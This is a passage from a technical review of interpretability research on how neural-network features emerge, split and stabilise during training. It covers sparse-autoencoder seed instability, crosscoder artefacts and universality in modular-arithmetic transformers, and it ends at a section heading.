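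The life-history study has a checkpoint at step 1,000, which falls at the turn, and its next one is at step 10,000. The near-random directions it found at step 1,000 may therefore reflect one early reorganisation of the whole layer, with much less change afterwards than the gap between checkpoints suggests.

More complex features tended to peak later. Ge and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of 100 features from 1 to 5, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with peak time, accounting for about 10% of the variation. Known types of feature arose in a clearer order. Features that respond to the previous token mostly arose between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while induction features and features sensitive to wider context mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

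They also report that most features, once formed, last for more than 60% of the checkpoints. But the checkpoints aren't evenly spaced, so a feature present from step 1,000 to step 9,000 covers 28% of the checkpoints but less than 6% of training.

#### When a feature begins to matter

The length of a decoder vector shows that a feature is present, but not that the model uses it for a particular task. *Crosscoding Through Time*, by Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, therefore adds a measure of effect. They trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of checkpoints from three language models. For choices such as "is" or "are", let m be the log-probability of the wrong word minus that of the right one. A feature's indirect effect (IE) at a checkpoint is the change in m when one sets the feature to zero, which they approximate using gradients. They then compare the sizes of the effects across checkpoints:

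$$\mathrm{RelIE}_c=\frac{|\mathrm{IE}_c|}{\sum_{c'}|\mathrm{IE}_{c'}|}$$

The following examples come from Pythia-1B after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens of training.

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letters "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| The ending "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

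Bayazit and colleagues conclude that the model moves from particular word pieces towards more general categories. The table also shows that a feature can lose its importance and regain it, as happens with "man". Dating features only by when they first become important would miss this.

The ratio leaves out the size and the sign of an effect. A feature with tiny effects at two checkpoints can get the same values as one with large effects, and a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another gets the same values as one that helps equally at both. Bayazit and colleagues reduce the problem of tiny effects by looking only at the ten features with the largest effect at each checkpoint, but the signs still need a separate check.

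#### A dictionary for weights

In October 2026, He, Shen and colleagues applied the crosscoder idea to weights. A readout has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and each token keeps the same row throughout training. They could therefore fit a dictionary to the rows at 32 checkpoints without running any text through the model. Their version also lets a feature be active for a token at some checkpoints and inactive at others, depending on the length of the feature's decoder vector.

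They compared the shared dictionary with separate SAEs on Pythia-160M, using 8,192 features in each case. The shared dictionary needed 1.9 to 3.5% of its features per row, while the separate SAEs needed 11 to 14%, and the share of variance it explained stayed within 0.1 of theirs at every checkpoint. It has about 403 million parameters, as many as the 32 separate SAEs together, so it is no smaller, but its features have the same numbering at every checkpoint.

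In three Pythia models, several kinds of change in the readout coincided between steps 512 and 1,600, and 20 of the 21 dictionaries fitted with different settings gave this same window. The histories of individual features were far less stable across settings. In Pythia-160M, fewer than 1% of features counted as persistent under a weak sparsity penalty and 83% under a strong one, though the fits with stronger penalties also used an extra loss term. In Pythia-1B, 24% of features seemed to peak early and decay, but only 0.02% did in a dictionary that left out the checkpoints before step 256.

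The period around step 1,000 stands out in activations, in the readout and in separately trained SAEs. These three results are not fully independent, because they all come from Pythia models, which share a data order and a learning rate that stops rising at step 1,430. In OLMo-2-7B, which has a different design and training method, the readout changed most between steps 9,000 and 28,000, but this change was not clearly larger than chance would produce.

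### A protocol for a small algorithmic transformer

Researchers have tried most of these methods only in language models. In modular addition, one can use them to match features without supplying the frequencies, then check the matches against the frequencies.

**Checkpoints.** Saving every 10 steps up to step 1,000 and every 100 steps up to step 40,000 gives 491 checkpoints. The standard model has about 226,000 weights, so the checkpoints take up roughly 1.3 gigabytes, including the optimiser's running averages. If a frequency with a strong signal turns by more than 20° between two checkpoints, one can restart from the earlier one and save more often. The rerun should reproduce the original training if the hardware and the number of threads are the same.

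For each of the 56 frequencies, including those that do not survive, principal angles compare the current plane with the planes at the previous and final checkpoints. A frequency already fixes which inputs belong together, so the input criterion applies to neurons, correlating each neuron's activations on all 12,769 pairs between checkpoints. The effect criterion measures how the loss changes when each frequency is removed from the logits, separately for training pairs and unseen pairs.

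Thresholds for matching should come from features known to be unrelated. A match should be closer than 99% of the matches between planes of different frequencies, or between neurons after shuffling the inputs. A birth or death should last five checkpoints before it counts. One could call a frequency crystallised once its plane stays within 10° of its final position and the neurons that carry it keep a correlation of at least 0.95 with their final activations. Repeating the analysis with 20° and 0.90 shows how much the crystallisation date depends on these choices.

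**Controls.** The following checks target different errors:

1. Take one checkpoint, permute its neurons and rotate its embedding, adjusting the other weights so that the output stays the same. A method based on inputs or effects should match every feature with its counterpart. A method based on directions should report the rotation.
2. Match two SAEs that trained on the same checkpoint with different seeds. All births and deaths are then false, and their number sets a baseline.
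3. For SAE-Track, keep training the SAE on an unchanged checkpoint for as long as it would have trained on the next one. Any drift comes from the SAE.
4. Follow each feature from the first checkpoint to the last and then match it backwards. Count how many features return to where they started.
5. For every dictionary feature, find the frequency to which it responds most strongly at each checkpoint. If a supposed history begins at frequency 14 and ends at frequency 35, at least one match along the way was probably wrong.

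The share of histories that fail the last check estimates the method's error rate. Running the check with separate SAEs, SAE-Track and a crosscoder on the same checkpoints would show which follows features best, at least on a task where the features are circles.

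## When an apparent birth, death or split comes from the measuring tool

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is itself a network trained from random weights. If a researcher trains one SAE on a language model at step 1,000 of the model's training and another at step 2,000, the two lists of features can differ because the model changed, because the SAEs' own training turned out differently, or both. Comparing the lists doesn't separate these causes. A Fourier transform doesn't have this problem, since it always gives the same result for the same weights.

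### Two dictionaries of one network

One can measure the dictionary's contribution by training it twice on the same fixed network. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched features with the Hungarian algorithm, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Two SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of them. Two smaller SAEs trained on Pythia-160M shared 42%.

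If someone had labelled the two Llama dictionaries as two checkpoints and applied the same rule, they would have concluded that 70% of the features had died and as many new ones had been born, even though the network hadn't changed.

The share of features without a match falls only slowly as more seeds are compared. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in one SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features had convincing explanations, so an interpretable feature may not reappear with another seed. The overlap between SAEs fell when the dictionary was larger or more features could be active at once, and rose with longer training. TopK SAEs, which keep only the k strongest features for each input, depended more on the seed than older SAEs that use a sparsity penalty.

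In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature is to reappear when an SAE is retrained. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE contained a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other 95 SAEs. Roughly 52% of features were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs), and 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%). Removing unstable features harmed the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to make up for their lower activity.

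An unstable feature may still reflect real structure. When several features lie in one small subspace, many sets of directions can describe it, and each SAE may learn a different set. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 80 in general directions and 20 in a single plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every SAE, while the 20 in the plane had a reappearance probability of about 0.25.

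Modular addition is especially prone to this problem because each key frequency corresponds to a plane. In the earlier example, two dictionaries each cover a plane with three directions. If one set is randomly rotated relative to the other, the average cosine between nearest directions is 0.83. In 24% of cases the cosine falls below 0.7, and none of the three directions has a match.

The evidence for reproducible subspaces in GPT-2 itself is less direct. The main directions among one SAE's unstable features explain the unstable features of another SAE almost as well as their own. But the unstable features have an effective dimension of 59 to 65% of the full space, and even a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of a typical direction, so the overlap is informative only above that level. Gerasimov and colleagues also say they haven't shown that every unstable feature arises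 this way.

### The similarity of random dictionaries

Many studies report an average similarity instead of counting matches. The usual measure is the mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS). For each direction a_i in dictionary A, find the most similar direction in dictionary B, then average over A:

$$\mathrm{MMCS}(A,B)=\frac{1}{n_A}\sum_i \max_j \cos(a_i,b_j)$$

The result can change when A and B are swapped, as *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* points out for dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 features. It is also well above zero for unrelated dictionaries, because taking the maximum over many comparisons selects one that is high by chance.

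To find the chance level, take one fixed direction and n random ones in d dimensions. Each cosine has mean 0 and variance 1/d and is approximately normal, so the probability that it exceeds t is roughly e^(−dt²/2). The expected number of random directions that exceed t is n times this probability, which drops to 1 at

$$t\approx\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{d}}$$

This approximation is somewhat too high for dictionaries of ordinary size. The next table compares it with a more careful calculation of the average maximum for d = 128, the width of the standard modular-addition transformer.

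| Features in the dictionary | Simple formula | Average maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 1,024 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 2,048 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 4,096 | 0.36 | 0.31 |

These numbers fit an older observation in *Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, which describes six dictionaries with 256 to 8,192 features, trained on 128-dimensional activations of a small language model. The similarity scores it reports have one peak near 1 and another near 0.3, about where random directions would fall.

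### Reconstruction settles before the features do

*Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, a 2026 workshop paper by Bright Liu, applies such a baseline to SAEs on a transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113, with d = 128. The reconstruction loss stopped improving by epoch 20 of SAE training, when two SAEs with different seeds were still no more alike than random dictionaries. Their MMCS kept rising for more than 1,000 further epochs and levelled off at 0.73, or 2.44 times the chance level.

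These two figures imply a chance level of 0.73/2.44 = 0.30. In the table, this corresponds to a dictionary of about 2,000 features, whereas the simple formula gives 0.30 at about 320 features. Liu derives the baseline from the exact statistics of random unit vectors, and it agrees with simulated dictionaries to within 0.03%.

An MMCS of 0.73 could mean that about 61% of features have a perfect partner and the rest have one at the chance level of 0.30 (0.61 × 1 + 0.39 × 0.30 = 0.73), or that every feature has a partner with a cosine of 0.73. The score is therefore not the percentage of features that match. Multiples of chance are also hard to compare between models, because the chance level varies. Liu reports 4.3 to 4.7 times chance for Pythia-410M, which has 1,024 dimensions. With 4,096 features, the chance level would be 0.11, so 4.5 times chance would be an MMCS of only about 0.51.

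The gap between the two timescales can seriously mislead anyone tracking features. A researcher who trains a new SAE at each checkpoint and stops when the reconstruction loss flattens could find almost no matches between neighbouring checkpoints, even if the transformer had stopped changing. If the SAEs for later checkpoints are trained for longer, the matches improve and the network's features seem to settle.

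A brief rise in agreement between SAEs can also be misleading. SAEs often contain dead features, which never become active, and some training methods periodically restart them. In Liu's experiment, restarting them raised the MMCS to 0.888 at epoch 10, but it then fell below that of the runs without restarts. Liu attributes the peak to the training procedure. A likely cause is that both SAEs restart their dead features from the same poorly reconstructed inputs, so the new directions are similar before either SAE has learned much from those inputs.

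Larger studies also find that agreement depends on training length. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Pythia-70M with three seeds. With 64 features active at a time, 15% of the features that clearly either did or didn't recur were stable after 50 million training tokens, and 76% were stable after a billion. With 256 active, almost none were stable at any training length. Gerasimov and colleagues found that about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens, so more training reduces the instability but doesn't eliminate it.

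The life-history study of Pythia trained each SAE on about 1/200 as many tokens as the shortest of these runs. It matched features by their activations, so these percentages don't apply to it, but its counts of births and deaths still need their own baseline from SAEs that differ only in seed.

### Splits that come from the dictionary's capacity

A larger dictionary often replaces one general feature with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Using the same dictionary size at every checkpoint doesn't always prevent it.

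Early in training, a modular-addition network has similar signals at all 56 frequencies, so a dictionary with 2,048 features would give each frequency about 37 if it divided them evenly. Once only five frequencies remain, each could get about 410. That is more than the 113 possible answers, so features that once covered a 10° arc of the circle could be replaced by ones that respond to a single answer. Each surviving frequency would seem to split into ever finer features, although the only change in the network was that the other frequencies disappeared.

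Average similarity can hide such changes. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) compares a dictionary with one twice as large. In the first layer, the similarity between each feature in the smaller dictionary and its closest match in the larger one averages 0.94, but only a little over 80% of the smaller dictionary's features have a match above 0.9.

Feature absorption is easier to mistake for a real change in meaning. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a general feature for words that start with L and a specific one for "lion". Once the specific feature exists, the general one may not activate on "lion", because the measuring tool's training favors using one feature over two. The history then shows a "lion" feature appearing and the general one narrowing, even if the network still represents the first letter of "lion" as before.

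A feature that loses one word to absorption rarely appears to die. If a rare feature is either fully on or off, the correlation between its old and new activations is about the square root of the share of inputs it keeps. With a correlation threshold of 0.5, it has to lose about three quarters of its inputs before it counts as dead.

According to Paulo and Belrose, absorption becomes more common as an SAE trains for longer. This is a particular concern for SAE-Track, where each checkpoint's SAE continues from the previous one and so has seen more data. The feature for "firm" may have come to respond only to companies because Pythia changed, or because another feature absorbed "hold firm". One could check by training the early checkpoint's SAE on that checkpoint for as many tokens as the later SAE received. If the feature still narrows, Pythia's training didn't cause it.

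In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decompose a network's weights instead of its activations and report less feature splitting than with activation-based dictionaries. They demonstrate the method on an already trained language model with 67 million parameters.

### Shared features that look exclusive

Crosscoders avoid separate dictionaries, but their sparsity penalty can also create false births. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studied this by comparing a base model with the chat model made from it. Earlier work had treated a feature as new in the chat model if its decoder vector for the base model had almost zero length. The paper identifies two ways this test can fail.

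They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose that a feature has an activation of 1 whenever it is active and a true strength s in one model. The crosscoder chooses a decoder length w to minimise the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the length:

$$(s-w)^2+\lambda w \quad\Rightarrow\quad w=\max\left(0,\ s-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

With λ = 0.4, true strengths of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 at four checkpoints become lengths of 0, 0, 0.3 and 0.8. The feature exists at all four checkpoints but seems to form at the third. Its growth over the last interval also looks steeper, because it starts from 38% of the maximum instead of 50%.

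In the second, latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents a shared concept with one feature in the chat model and with others in the base model. The penalty does not prevent this. For one shared feature with activation f and a decoder length of 1 in each model, the penalty is f(1 + 1) = 2f. For two features, each exclusive to one model and active on the same inputs, it is also f + f = 2f. Across checkpoints, this would produce a false death together with a false birth.

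To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. They take a supposedly chat-only feature and find the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations:

$$\beta^{\text{base}}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_x\left\lVert \beta f(x)\,d^{\text{chat}}-h^{\text{base}}(x)\right\rVert^2,\qquad \nu=\frac{\beta^{\text{base}}}{\beta^{\text{chat}}}$$

A ratio ν near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models contain it equally. The same test detects shrinkage when applied to the part of the activations that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct, and decoupling when applied to the reconstructed part. In Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 features that an ordinary crosscoder had marked as chat-only failed these tests.

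The proposed correction replaces the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features across a batch of inputs. BatchTopK does not directly penalise decoder lengths, and a duplicated feature takes up two of the fixed places instead of one. Most of the chat-only features in this crosscoder passed. They also affected behaviour. Adding the more chat-specific half of the selected features to the base model's activations closed 50% of the gap to the chat model over the first nine tokens of a response, compared with 6% for the other half.

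The crosscoders that Ge and colleagues trained on Pythia checkpoints also penalise decoder length, so some features may have formed earlier and more gradually than they appear to. Latent scaling would need to be adapted to check this, because it tests for the later direction in the earlier activations. Feature directions before and after step 1,000 are nearly perpendicular, so it could miss a feature that already existed in another direction. A better version would let the direction vary too, by regressing the early activations on f(x) and comparing the fit with one for shuffled activations.

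However, in GPT-2 experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues, about 10% of features were unstable in BatchTopK SAEs, compared with less than 1% in SAEs with a penalty, though the latter reconstructed activations less accurately. If crosscoders behave similarly, using BatchTopK to correct one artefact increases another. Minder and colleagues note that their method can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has started to respond to different inputs.

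### Subtracting false births

The matching protocol already included two SAEs with different seeds on one checkpoint, as a baseline for false births. For a series of checkpoints, one can extend it as follows:

1. Train two dictionaries with different seeds at every checkpoint, using the same size, data and number of tokens. Stop when their agreement levels off, not when the reconstruction loss does.
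2. Match the two dictionaries from the same checkpoint. The unmatched share is the false-birth rate q.
3. For features without a match, compare the subspaces they span. In modular addition, group the features by frequency and compare the planes.
4. Add synthetic features with a known history to the activations. One could have constant strength at every checkpoint, one could grow steadily from zero, and two could share a direction until a chosen step and then separate.

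The method should report no births or deaths for the constant feature. The growing feature shows how late the method detects a birth, and the pair shows whether it can detect a split.

Dead features need to be removed first, because their roughly random directions would count as new each time. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) counts a feature as alive only if the cosine similarity between its encoder and decoder directions is above 0.1. Scores that summarise a whole dictionary also need to be repeated. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audits a standard set of quality scores, partly by rerunning them with new seeds on an unchanged SAE, and recommends against using two of them.

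Suppose each dictionary has 2,000 live features. When two dictionaries from step 1,000 differ only in their seed, 40% of the features in each have no match in the other, so q = 0.40. When a dictionary from step 2,000 is compared with one from step 1,000, 52% of the later features have no match, which gives a raw count of 1,040 births. Subtracting the 800 expected from the seed alone leaves 240.

But this subtraction removes too much, because only features that already existed can be false births. If a share g is really new and never finds a match, the unmatched share u is

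$$u=g+(1-g)\,q \quad\Rightarrow\quad g=\frac{u-q}{1-q}=\frac{0.52-0.40}{0.60}=0.20$$

The better estimate is 400 births, less than half the raw count. If q ranged from 0.37 to 0.43 across other pairs of seeds, the estimate would range from about 320 to 480. The calculation assumes that surviving features are as easy to find at both checkpoints, so one should also repeat it with q from step 2,000.

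The rate has to be measured separately for each part of training. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable across seeds. A comparison that starts at step 0 therefore produces many false births and deaths. As q approaches 1, the formula divides by almost zero, and the data can no longer be used to estimate how many features are new. The life-history study found rapid turnover over Pythia's first 1,000 steps, which also start from a random network.

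The formula estimates how many births are real, but not which ones. To check an individual feature, one can require that it appear in both dictionaries at the later checkpoint and in neither at the earlier one. Suppose a feature existed all along and each SAE finds it with probability p. If one later dictionary contains it, the chance of a false birth is p(1 − p)², which is at most 15%. With a single dictionary at each checkpoint, that chance would be 1 − p, or 67% for a feature with p = 1/3.

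When training a second dictionary isn't practical, it may help to predict which features are stable from the first. Using six statistics of a single SAE, Lim and colleagues could rank a stable feature above an unstable one 87% of the time. The best single predictor was how close a feature's direction is to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Contrary to what they expected, features in crowded regions were more likely to recur. To check that crowding didn't just produce accidental matches, they rotated the other dictionary at random, and no pair passed the threshold of 0.7. The real matches also responded to the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90. However, a predictor fitted to SAEs after 50 million tokens was right only 70% of the time after a billion, so one fitted at an early checkpoint may not work at a later one.

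### Which claims about timing hold up

None of this affects results that don't need a learned dictionary, such as the Fourier signals that Ding and colleagues followed, the restricted and excluded losses of Nanda and colleagues, and the angles between subspaces of Pythia's readout. A change of seed in an SAE can't produce these results, though they have other weaknesses.

Claims about a whole layer are the most secure of those based on dictionaries. The early change in Pythia's readout appeared under nearly all the dictionary settings, and the angles between subspaces indicate about the same period. Coarse results can hold even when individual features don't recur. In networks trained to solve differential equations, *PhysSAE* (2026) finds an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35 between matched features from different SAE seeds, but its measure of where causal effects are concentrated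 is stable across network seeds.

SAE-Track's finding that directions settle late has partial support from its backward run, but still lacks the control on an unchanged checkpoint.

Claims about individual births, deaths and lifetimes are much less certain. For example, the share of persistent features in Pythia-160M's readout varied greatly with the sparsity settings. No published feature history appears to subtract a false-birth rate measured on unchanged checkpoints, or to test its dates with planted features. We therefore don't yet know how many of Pythia's features really appear within a given interval, how abruptly they appear, or how often one splits into several.

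The causes of an apparent change can be separated in practice. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) first retrains only the dictionary, with five seeds, while the underlying network stays fixed. It then fixes the dictionary and retrains the stage that selects among its features.

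## What a finished model does and does not show about its features

Most interpretability research studies only a model's last checkpoint. Even in the small networks that researchers understand best, that checkpoint can contain features that the network does not use, that another run would not have learned, or that were still changing when training ended.

### Features that are present but unused

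In the network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed, the embedding has substantial weight at six frequencies, but the later layers make significant use of only five. The sixth may be left over from earlier in training, when more frequencies were competing.

Weight decay makes this less likely. The cleanup phase ended at epoch 14,000, and training continued to epoch 40,000. If only weight decay had acted on the sixth frequency during those 26,000 epochs, it would have shrunk to less than a hundred-billionth of its size. So the loss gradient either still maintains the frequency or stopped maintaining it late in the run. Because AdamW rescales gradients, even a very small effect on the loss could be enough to maintain it.

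The single-frequency ablations in the paper can't settle this, because they remove frequencies from the logits. Neurons partly convert a wave of frequency k into waves at multiples of k, so the sixth frequency could enter through the embedding and affect the logits at a different frequency. Four further tests would help:

1. Remove the frequency from the embedding, and measure the loss on training pairs and unseen pairs separately. If the loss rises only on the training pairs, the frequency belongs to what remains of the memorised solution.
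2. Compute the excluded loss for this frequency at every earlier checkpoint. (Nanda and colleagues mention computing it separately for all 56 frequencies.) A rise followed by a fall would show that the network once relied on it.
3. Continue training. Without support, the frequency's Fourier signal should halve about every 350 steps.
4. Delete the frequency and continue training. If it returns, training is maintaining it.

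The frequency is a remnant if removing it has no effect, the network used it earlier, and it decays without returning.

The attention heads of the same network show how a clear pattern can mislead. In each of the four heads, the attention from the equals sign to a follows a wave of one frequency almost exactly. Two heads share frequency 42, but with opposite signs: the coefficient of the cosine is 0.27 in one and −0.26 in the other. They also pass on nearly the same information from any token they attend to. If the first head gives a share A of its attention to a, the second gives about 1 − A, and their combined output is proportional to

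$$\big[A+(1-A)\big]E_a+\big[(1-A)+A\big]E_b = E_a+E_b$$

The waves cancel, and the two heads add the embeddings of a and b. Someone who examined only one head would probably conclude that it multiplies waves of frequency 42. Nanda and colleagues suspect that weight decay keeps the embedding small and that the network uses these two heads to amplify it.

A large feature isn't necessarily important either. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the analysis of modular addition to other finite groups, such as the 120 permutations of five objects. The network receives two permutations and must output the result of applying both. The features here are representations in the mathematical sense, which assign a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. In modular addition, the matrices are 2 × 2 rotations,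 with one representation per frequency.

The network they studied most closely, an MLP, learned the sign representation, which is a single number (+1 or −1), and the standard representation, which uses 4 × 4 matrices. The sign accounts for about 26% of the variance in the logits and the standard representation for 59%. Removing the standard representation from the logits raises the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.23, but removing the sign raises it only to 0.0006. Without the sign, the loss is 250 times higher but the correct answer still gets a probability of about 99.9%, so whether the network "uses" the sign depends on how large an effect counts as use.

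The mismatch between share of variance and effect on the loss is even larger in the neurons that carry the standard representation. About 77% of their variance depends on only one of the two inputs, and 11% on the combined permutation. Removing the 77% from their output doesn't change the loss, while removing the 11% raises it to 7.55.

Ablating the finished network is enough to discover this, but its training history suggests why the network learned the sign at all. It learned the sign around epoch 250 and the standard representation around epoch 50,000. The sign is easy to learn, but the network can't solve the task with it alone because 60 of the 120 permutations share each sign.

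### Features that another run might not have

Chughtai and colleagues also trained 50 networks on this task, changing only the seed. The sign and standard representations appeared most often. A second four-dimensional representation and two five-dimensional ones appeared less often, and the six-dimensional one never appeared. Most networks learned two representations, but some learned more. Simplicity explains only part of this pattern, because fewer networks learned the second four-dimensional representation than the standard one, even though it performs better for the same total weight.

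They then examined MLPs and transformers on seven groups, with four seeds each, and found the same general algorithm throughout. It turns the inputs into matrices, multiplies them, and compares the product with each possible answer. They call this weak universality, meaning that the family of features is predictable, but not which members of it a network learns, how many it learns, or in what order. Strong universality would require the same features in every run.

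The evidence for the common algorithm is weaker in some cases. For transformers that add modulo 118, keeping only the components that the algorithm predicts gives an average loss of 0.26, compared with 0.0000002 for the complete networks. Either these transformers also use something else, or the list of key frequencies was incomplete for at least one seed.

#### The same circle under another name

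In modular addition, two runs with different frequencies may differ only in how we number the tokens. If m is a constant that isn't a multiple of the prime p, we can rename every token t as mt modulo p, and addition still works because ma + mb = m(a + b). With p = 7 and m = 2, for example, 3 + 5 = 1 becomes 6 + 3 = 2.

The renaming changes the frequency, because the position of a token on its circle is

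$$\frac{kt}{p}=\frac{k\,m^{-1}u}{p}\quad\text{(ignoring full turns)}$$

where m⁻¹ is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by m modulo p. A circle of frequency k therefore becomes one of frequency km⁻¹. For a prime p, some m turns any frequency into any other. A circle of frequency 14 and one of frequency 35 support the same calculation with the numbers in a different order. If the starting weights and the data split don't favour particular tokens, every frequency must also be equally likely to survive across seeds. The fact that one run kept frequency 14 then tells us nothing general about the task.

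Renaming multiplies every frequency in a set by the same constant, so not all sets of frequencies are equivalent. The table gives three sets for p = 11. Each answer's score is the sum of two cosines, so the correct answer scores 2.

| Key frequencies | Score of the strongest wrong answer | Its distance from the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.26 | 1 |
| 3 and 5 | 1.26 | 4 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.70 | 1 |

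Multiplying 1 and 2 by 3 gives 3 and 6, and frequency 6 produces the same circle as frequency 5. The first two sets are therefore the same solution with the numbers relabeled. The third set is a different solution, and it separates the answers better.

Three of Nanda and colleagues' runs ended with four key frequencies each: 2, 9, 19 and 31 in one; 31, 45, 49 and 52 in another; and 17, 32, 42 and 51 in the third. None of the 56 distinct renamings for p = 113 turns one of these sets into another, so the runs differ in more than their numbering. The ratios between frequencies are a better basis for comparing runs than the frequencies themselves. On the permutation task, the choice between the sign and the standard representation is a real difference, because no renaming can turn a single number into a 4 × 4 matrix.

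#### Similarity depends on the level of description

Runs can also differ in how they use their circles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports sharp transitions between the clock and pizza algorithms as network width and attention strength change. Networks often contain several imperfect copies of the pizza algorithm side by side, and sometimes more complicated solutions.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* uses renaming to set aside some of these differences. In a pizza network with p = 59, one group of neurons has frequency 15. Since 59/15 is about 3.9, a neuron in this group that responds strongly to a number also responds strongly to the numbers 4 above and below it, so it roughly indicates the remainder after division by 4. Other groups give other approximate remainders, and together the groups identify the answer. After renaming, the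 pizza neurons look almost identical to neurons that simply add two waves, and a clock network combines its groups of neurons in the same way.

The two papers are compatible because they describe networks at different levels of detail. The description "combine several approximate remainders" would help a researcher predict what kind of neurons a new run will produce, but editing a particular network still requires knowing which frequencies it uses and how it combines them.

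Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looks for what stays the same across runs without assuming an algorithm. The method extracts a small subspace, the core, from a layer's activations:

1. Record the activations for N inputs, subtract their average, and stack them as the rows of a matrix H.
2. For each input, compute how strongly each output responds to a small change in each activation. Stack these derivatives in a matrix J.
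3. Decompose the product HJᵀ = UΣVᵀ. A direction scores highly only if the activations vary along it and the outputs respond to it.
4. Take the first r columns of U and map them back into activation space with Hᵀ. They span the core.

If P projects an activation vector h onto the core, then Ph keeps only the core and h − Ph removes it. The core is sufficient if the network still performs the task when Ph replaces h, and necessary if replacing h with h − Ph reduces performance to about chance.

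In the simplest case, three transformers learned to predict sequences built from four symbols, in which each symbol repeats with probability 0.75 and otherwise gives way to the next. In each network, a core of only three of the 64 dimensions passed both tests. The three cores lay in nearly perpendicular directions, as expected, since networks are free to rotate their activations. But when Schiffman fitted a matrix to predict each core's next state from its current one, the eigenvalues closely matched those of the process that generated the symbols. Eigenvalues don't depend on the choice of coordinates, so they can be used to compare networks whose cores lie in different directions.

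The cores' activations also had correlations near 0.99 across networks after the best linear alignment. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because even random three-dimensional subspaces reached 0.89 and 0.65 for the first two correlations. Only the third correlation clearly separated the two, at 0.95 for cores and 0.16 for random subspaces.

For modular addition, the eigenvalues differed between seeds, because each frequency contributes its own pair. All the networks learned rotations, but the rotations differed. Schiffman's results therefore also fit weak universality.

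Language models have many more features, and researchers can't list them in advance. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 training runs to the Pythia family, for ten seeds at each of five model sizes, and finds that performance, internal representations and the course of training are largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. These results give some support for applying an approximate timeline from one run to another. They don't show that the same individual features recur, and comparing learned dictionaries to find out would be complicated because the dictionaries also depend on their own seeds. Runs can easily learn different features on a similar timeline, as did the five runs of Nanda and colleagues, which all memorised at about the same time.

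### Features that keep changing after generalisation

Schiffman also tracked cores through training in three two-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 53. The networks trained on half of the 2,809 possible pairs, with a weight decay of 1 and dropout, which randomly switches off a tenth of the activations at each update. Test accuracy stayed near chance until about epoch 800, when cores that passed both tests also appeared.

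The tests partly guarantee this coincidence, because both use accuracy on unseen pairs, and removing a core can't reduce accuracy to chance if it is already at chance. For a measurement that doesn't depend on accuracy, Schiffman fitted a matrix that maps the average core activation for each answer c to the average for c + 1. A rotation has eigenvalues of magnitude 1. The fitted eigenvalues had scattered magnitudes below 1 before generalisation and moved to magnitude 1 at generalisation.

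At epoch 900, Schiffman copied each network and switched off weight decay in one copy. With weight decay, the core grew from about 15 dimensions to about 50 by epoch 20,000, and the number of frequencies approached the maximum of 26. Without weight decay, the core stayed compact and used few frequencies.

The number of dimensions sufficient for the task hardly changed, while the number one had to remove to destroy performance rose sharply. Redundancy explains the difference, because if several frequencies can each support the right answer, a few are enough to keep the network working, but an ablation has to remove nearly all of them to make it fail. At epoch 2,000, keeping 10 dimensions preserved accuracy, but reducing it to chance required removing 18. When Schiffman ranked the same directions randomly, these numbers were 44 and 49, so the method does put the important directions first.

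The core sizes measured late in training are less reliable. The output can depend on at most 53 directions in this setup, but after epoch 7,000 the measured core was larger than that in 30% of cases.

#### Why weight decay might add frequencies

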